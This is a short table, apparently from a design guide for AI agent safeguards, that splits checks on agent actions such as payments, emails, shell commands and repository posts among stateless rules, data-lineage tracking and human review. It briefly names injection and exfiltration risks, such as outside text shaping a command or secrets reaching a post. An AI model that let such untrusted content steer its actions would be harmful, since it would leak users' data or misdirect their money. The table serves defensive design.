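| Action | What the stateless check settles | What needs lineage | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public page | Whether the rules permit the site and the tool only reads | Whether the web address contains secret data, and how far to trust the returned text | Usually nothing |
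| Email a summary to the boss | Whether the recipient is the one the user named | Whether confidential material from another source reached the body | Whether the summary is accurate, if the boss will act on it |
| Pay a known supplier | Whether the account is on the payee list and the amount is below a fixed limit | Whether the account and amount came from the right bill or record | An unusual amount, or a bill that names a different approved payee |
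| Pay a new supplier | That the account is not on the list, so the payment must wait | Whether the account number came only from the bill | Confirming the account through a contact found elsewhere |
| Run a shell command | Whether a fixed rule forbids the program or its visible arguments | Whether outside text shaped the command, and which secret files its output could contain | Irreversible changes that the request doesn't clearly cover |
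| Post to a public repository | Whether the repository and type of post match the request, and whether the text contains a recognisable password or key | Whether private code or other secrets reached the post, including in rewritten form | Any deliberate release of private material |
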